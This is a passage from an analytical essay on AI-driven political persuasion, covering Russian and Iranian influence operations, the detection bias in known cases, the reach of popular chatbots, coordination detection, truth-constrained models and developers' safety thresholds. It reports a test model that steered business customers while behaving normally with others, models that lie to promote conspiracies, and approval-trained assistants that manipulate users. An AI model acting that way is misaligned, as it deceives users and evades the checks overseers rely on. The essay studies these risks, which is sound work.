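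Tadepalli published his post five weeks later but relied on the scores from the first report, so his description of these operations as hilariously ineffective is out of date. The Russian case is a weak example of AI persuasion, though. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. AI contributed most directly to the deception by helping to produce fake leaked documents.

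The operators' own accounts of their success also warrant caution, because operators have a strong incentive to exaggerate a propaganda campaign's reach when they report to their bosses.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). About a dozen outlets published or republished the articles. The operation also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to attract little attention.

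This contrast supports the sceptics' point about attention and also shows a way round it. Someone commenting from an unknown account has to attract readers, whereas a fake journalist only has to persuade an editor at an established outlet, whose readers already trust it.

None of these measures of spread shows what readers came to believe. A false story that reaches a million people can have less effect than one that reaches a hundred officials, if only the officials act on it.

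### The cases nobody counts

Known operations are a biased sample, because clumsy ones are easier to catch. Suppose 15 operations are clumsy and 5 are skilful, and investigators find 80% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the skilful ones. They would find 12 clumsy operations and 1 skilful one. Someone reading their reports would conclude that about 8% of operations are skilful, when the true share is 25%.

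The bias is worse for persuasion than for most kinds of wrongdoing. A company that loses money to fraud usually finds out eventually, but a person who has been covertly persuaded believes they changed their mind for good reasons, so they have nothing to report. Outsiders learned of the Reddit experiment because the researchers disclosed it, which a propagandist would not have done.

If covert AI persuasion rarely worked, there would also be few reports of it succeeding, so the lack of reports is not evidence of hidden success. Observation can rule out a very large effect, such as a chatbot campaign that moved a national vote by ten points without anyone noticing, but it can't distinguish no effect from a half-point shift, which would be enough to decide a close election.

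Public evidence is also a poor measure of growth. The rise from a score of 2 to Category 5 could mean that influence operations are improving, that OpenAI is better at finding the effective ones, or that this operation happened to have capable local staff.

### Assistants that need no invitation

The sceptics' argument about attention applies to persuasion by strangers, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that the leading chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users in total in March 2025. If 1 in 100 of those users had asked something political on a given day, that would have been about 1.2 million conversations, roughly the number the researchers expected from showing their advert to half of all American adults.

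A chatbot can bring up politics even when the user doesn't. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny gives a playful example in which someone asks about dinner and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A single remark like that would probably do almost nothing. It might do more if a chatbot the user trusts made such remarks daily, but experiments have mostly measured single conversations, whose effects largely fade within months.

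Whoever controls how a popular assistant behaves therefore has an audience that no campaign can buy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* warns that malicious actors could gain control of systems that people rely on for election advice and use them for mass persuasion. A company could also use its own product this way, or a government could demand that it do so.

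This is an argument about what could happen. Neither Teeny nor the benchmarking study reports a measured case. A slant in a public assistant would be harder to hide than a covert Reddit account in one respect, because anyone can ask the assistant the same question thousands of times and look for bias. That check fails if the assistant behaves differently with different users. Hollinsworth and colleagues' test model did this, steering business customers while behaving normally with everyone else.

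### Defences on the same scale

An individual listener has to judge arguments, but a platform or developer can look for coordinated accounts. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for selling chips to China. A single post making that case may be sincere, but hundreds of fake accounts making it are suspicious even if the argument is good. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan argue in *Can AI persuade us?* that scale and coordination may matter more than how persuasive any one message is, because many accounts together can make a view seem widely shared.

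Looking for coordination avoids much of the trouble that detectors have with text. Investigators don't need to decide whether a half-truth is manipulative if they can show that one office in Russia runs all the accounts. OpenAI had an unusual advantage in its Russian case because the operators used its own product to describe their work to superiors. No developer would have that view of an operator who runs an open model on a private computer. The social platform would still see when and from where the accounts post, but not the instructions behind the posts.

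Platforms can also check what posts claim. Users of X can ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. In July 2025, X also began letting AI programs draft Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under a post if enough raters with differing views find them helpful. AI can be good at checking claims, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

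But the claims in that study came from conversations about well-documented policies. An hour-old rumour may have no reliable source to check it against, and a note that appears the next day doesn't reach people who have already read the post. The company that controls a platform's chatbot could also slant the chatbot's fact-checks as easily as any other answer.

Developers can act earlier by limiting what their models will argue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

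The models were much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A later correction also reversed the false belief, so a platform that catches a campaign late can still repair some of the damage if it can reach the same people.

False persuasion may spread less than its effect on individuals suggests. When participants in the same experiments wrote mock social media posts, conversations arguing against conspiracy theories improved the posts considerably, while conversations arguing for them made little difference. People may hesitate to publicly repeat a doubtful claim that they only half believe.

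These limits work only on models where they stay in place. A propagandist can remove the instruction to be accurate or train a small open model that never had it. Limits on popular assistants are still valuable because those assistants reach the most people.

### Which developers set a threshold

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. The developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list. OpenAI included it in 2024 and rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it rested mainly on people's opinions of how persuasive the messages were, when an experiment could have measured changes in attitude.

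In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. But that September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could be used to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and AI research, but none for persuasion.

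OpenAI's choice makes some sense if the main danger is misuse by outsiders, because investigators can ban accounts but can't use a capability score to identify which ones to ban. It addresses the risk from the company's own assistant less well, because a model that its developer has trained to win approval could manipulate users without any outsider misusing it.

A threshold would also need to account for reach. Two chatbots with the same effect per conversation would score the same in a laboratory, even if one had a hundred users and the other a hundred million.
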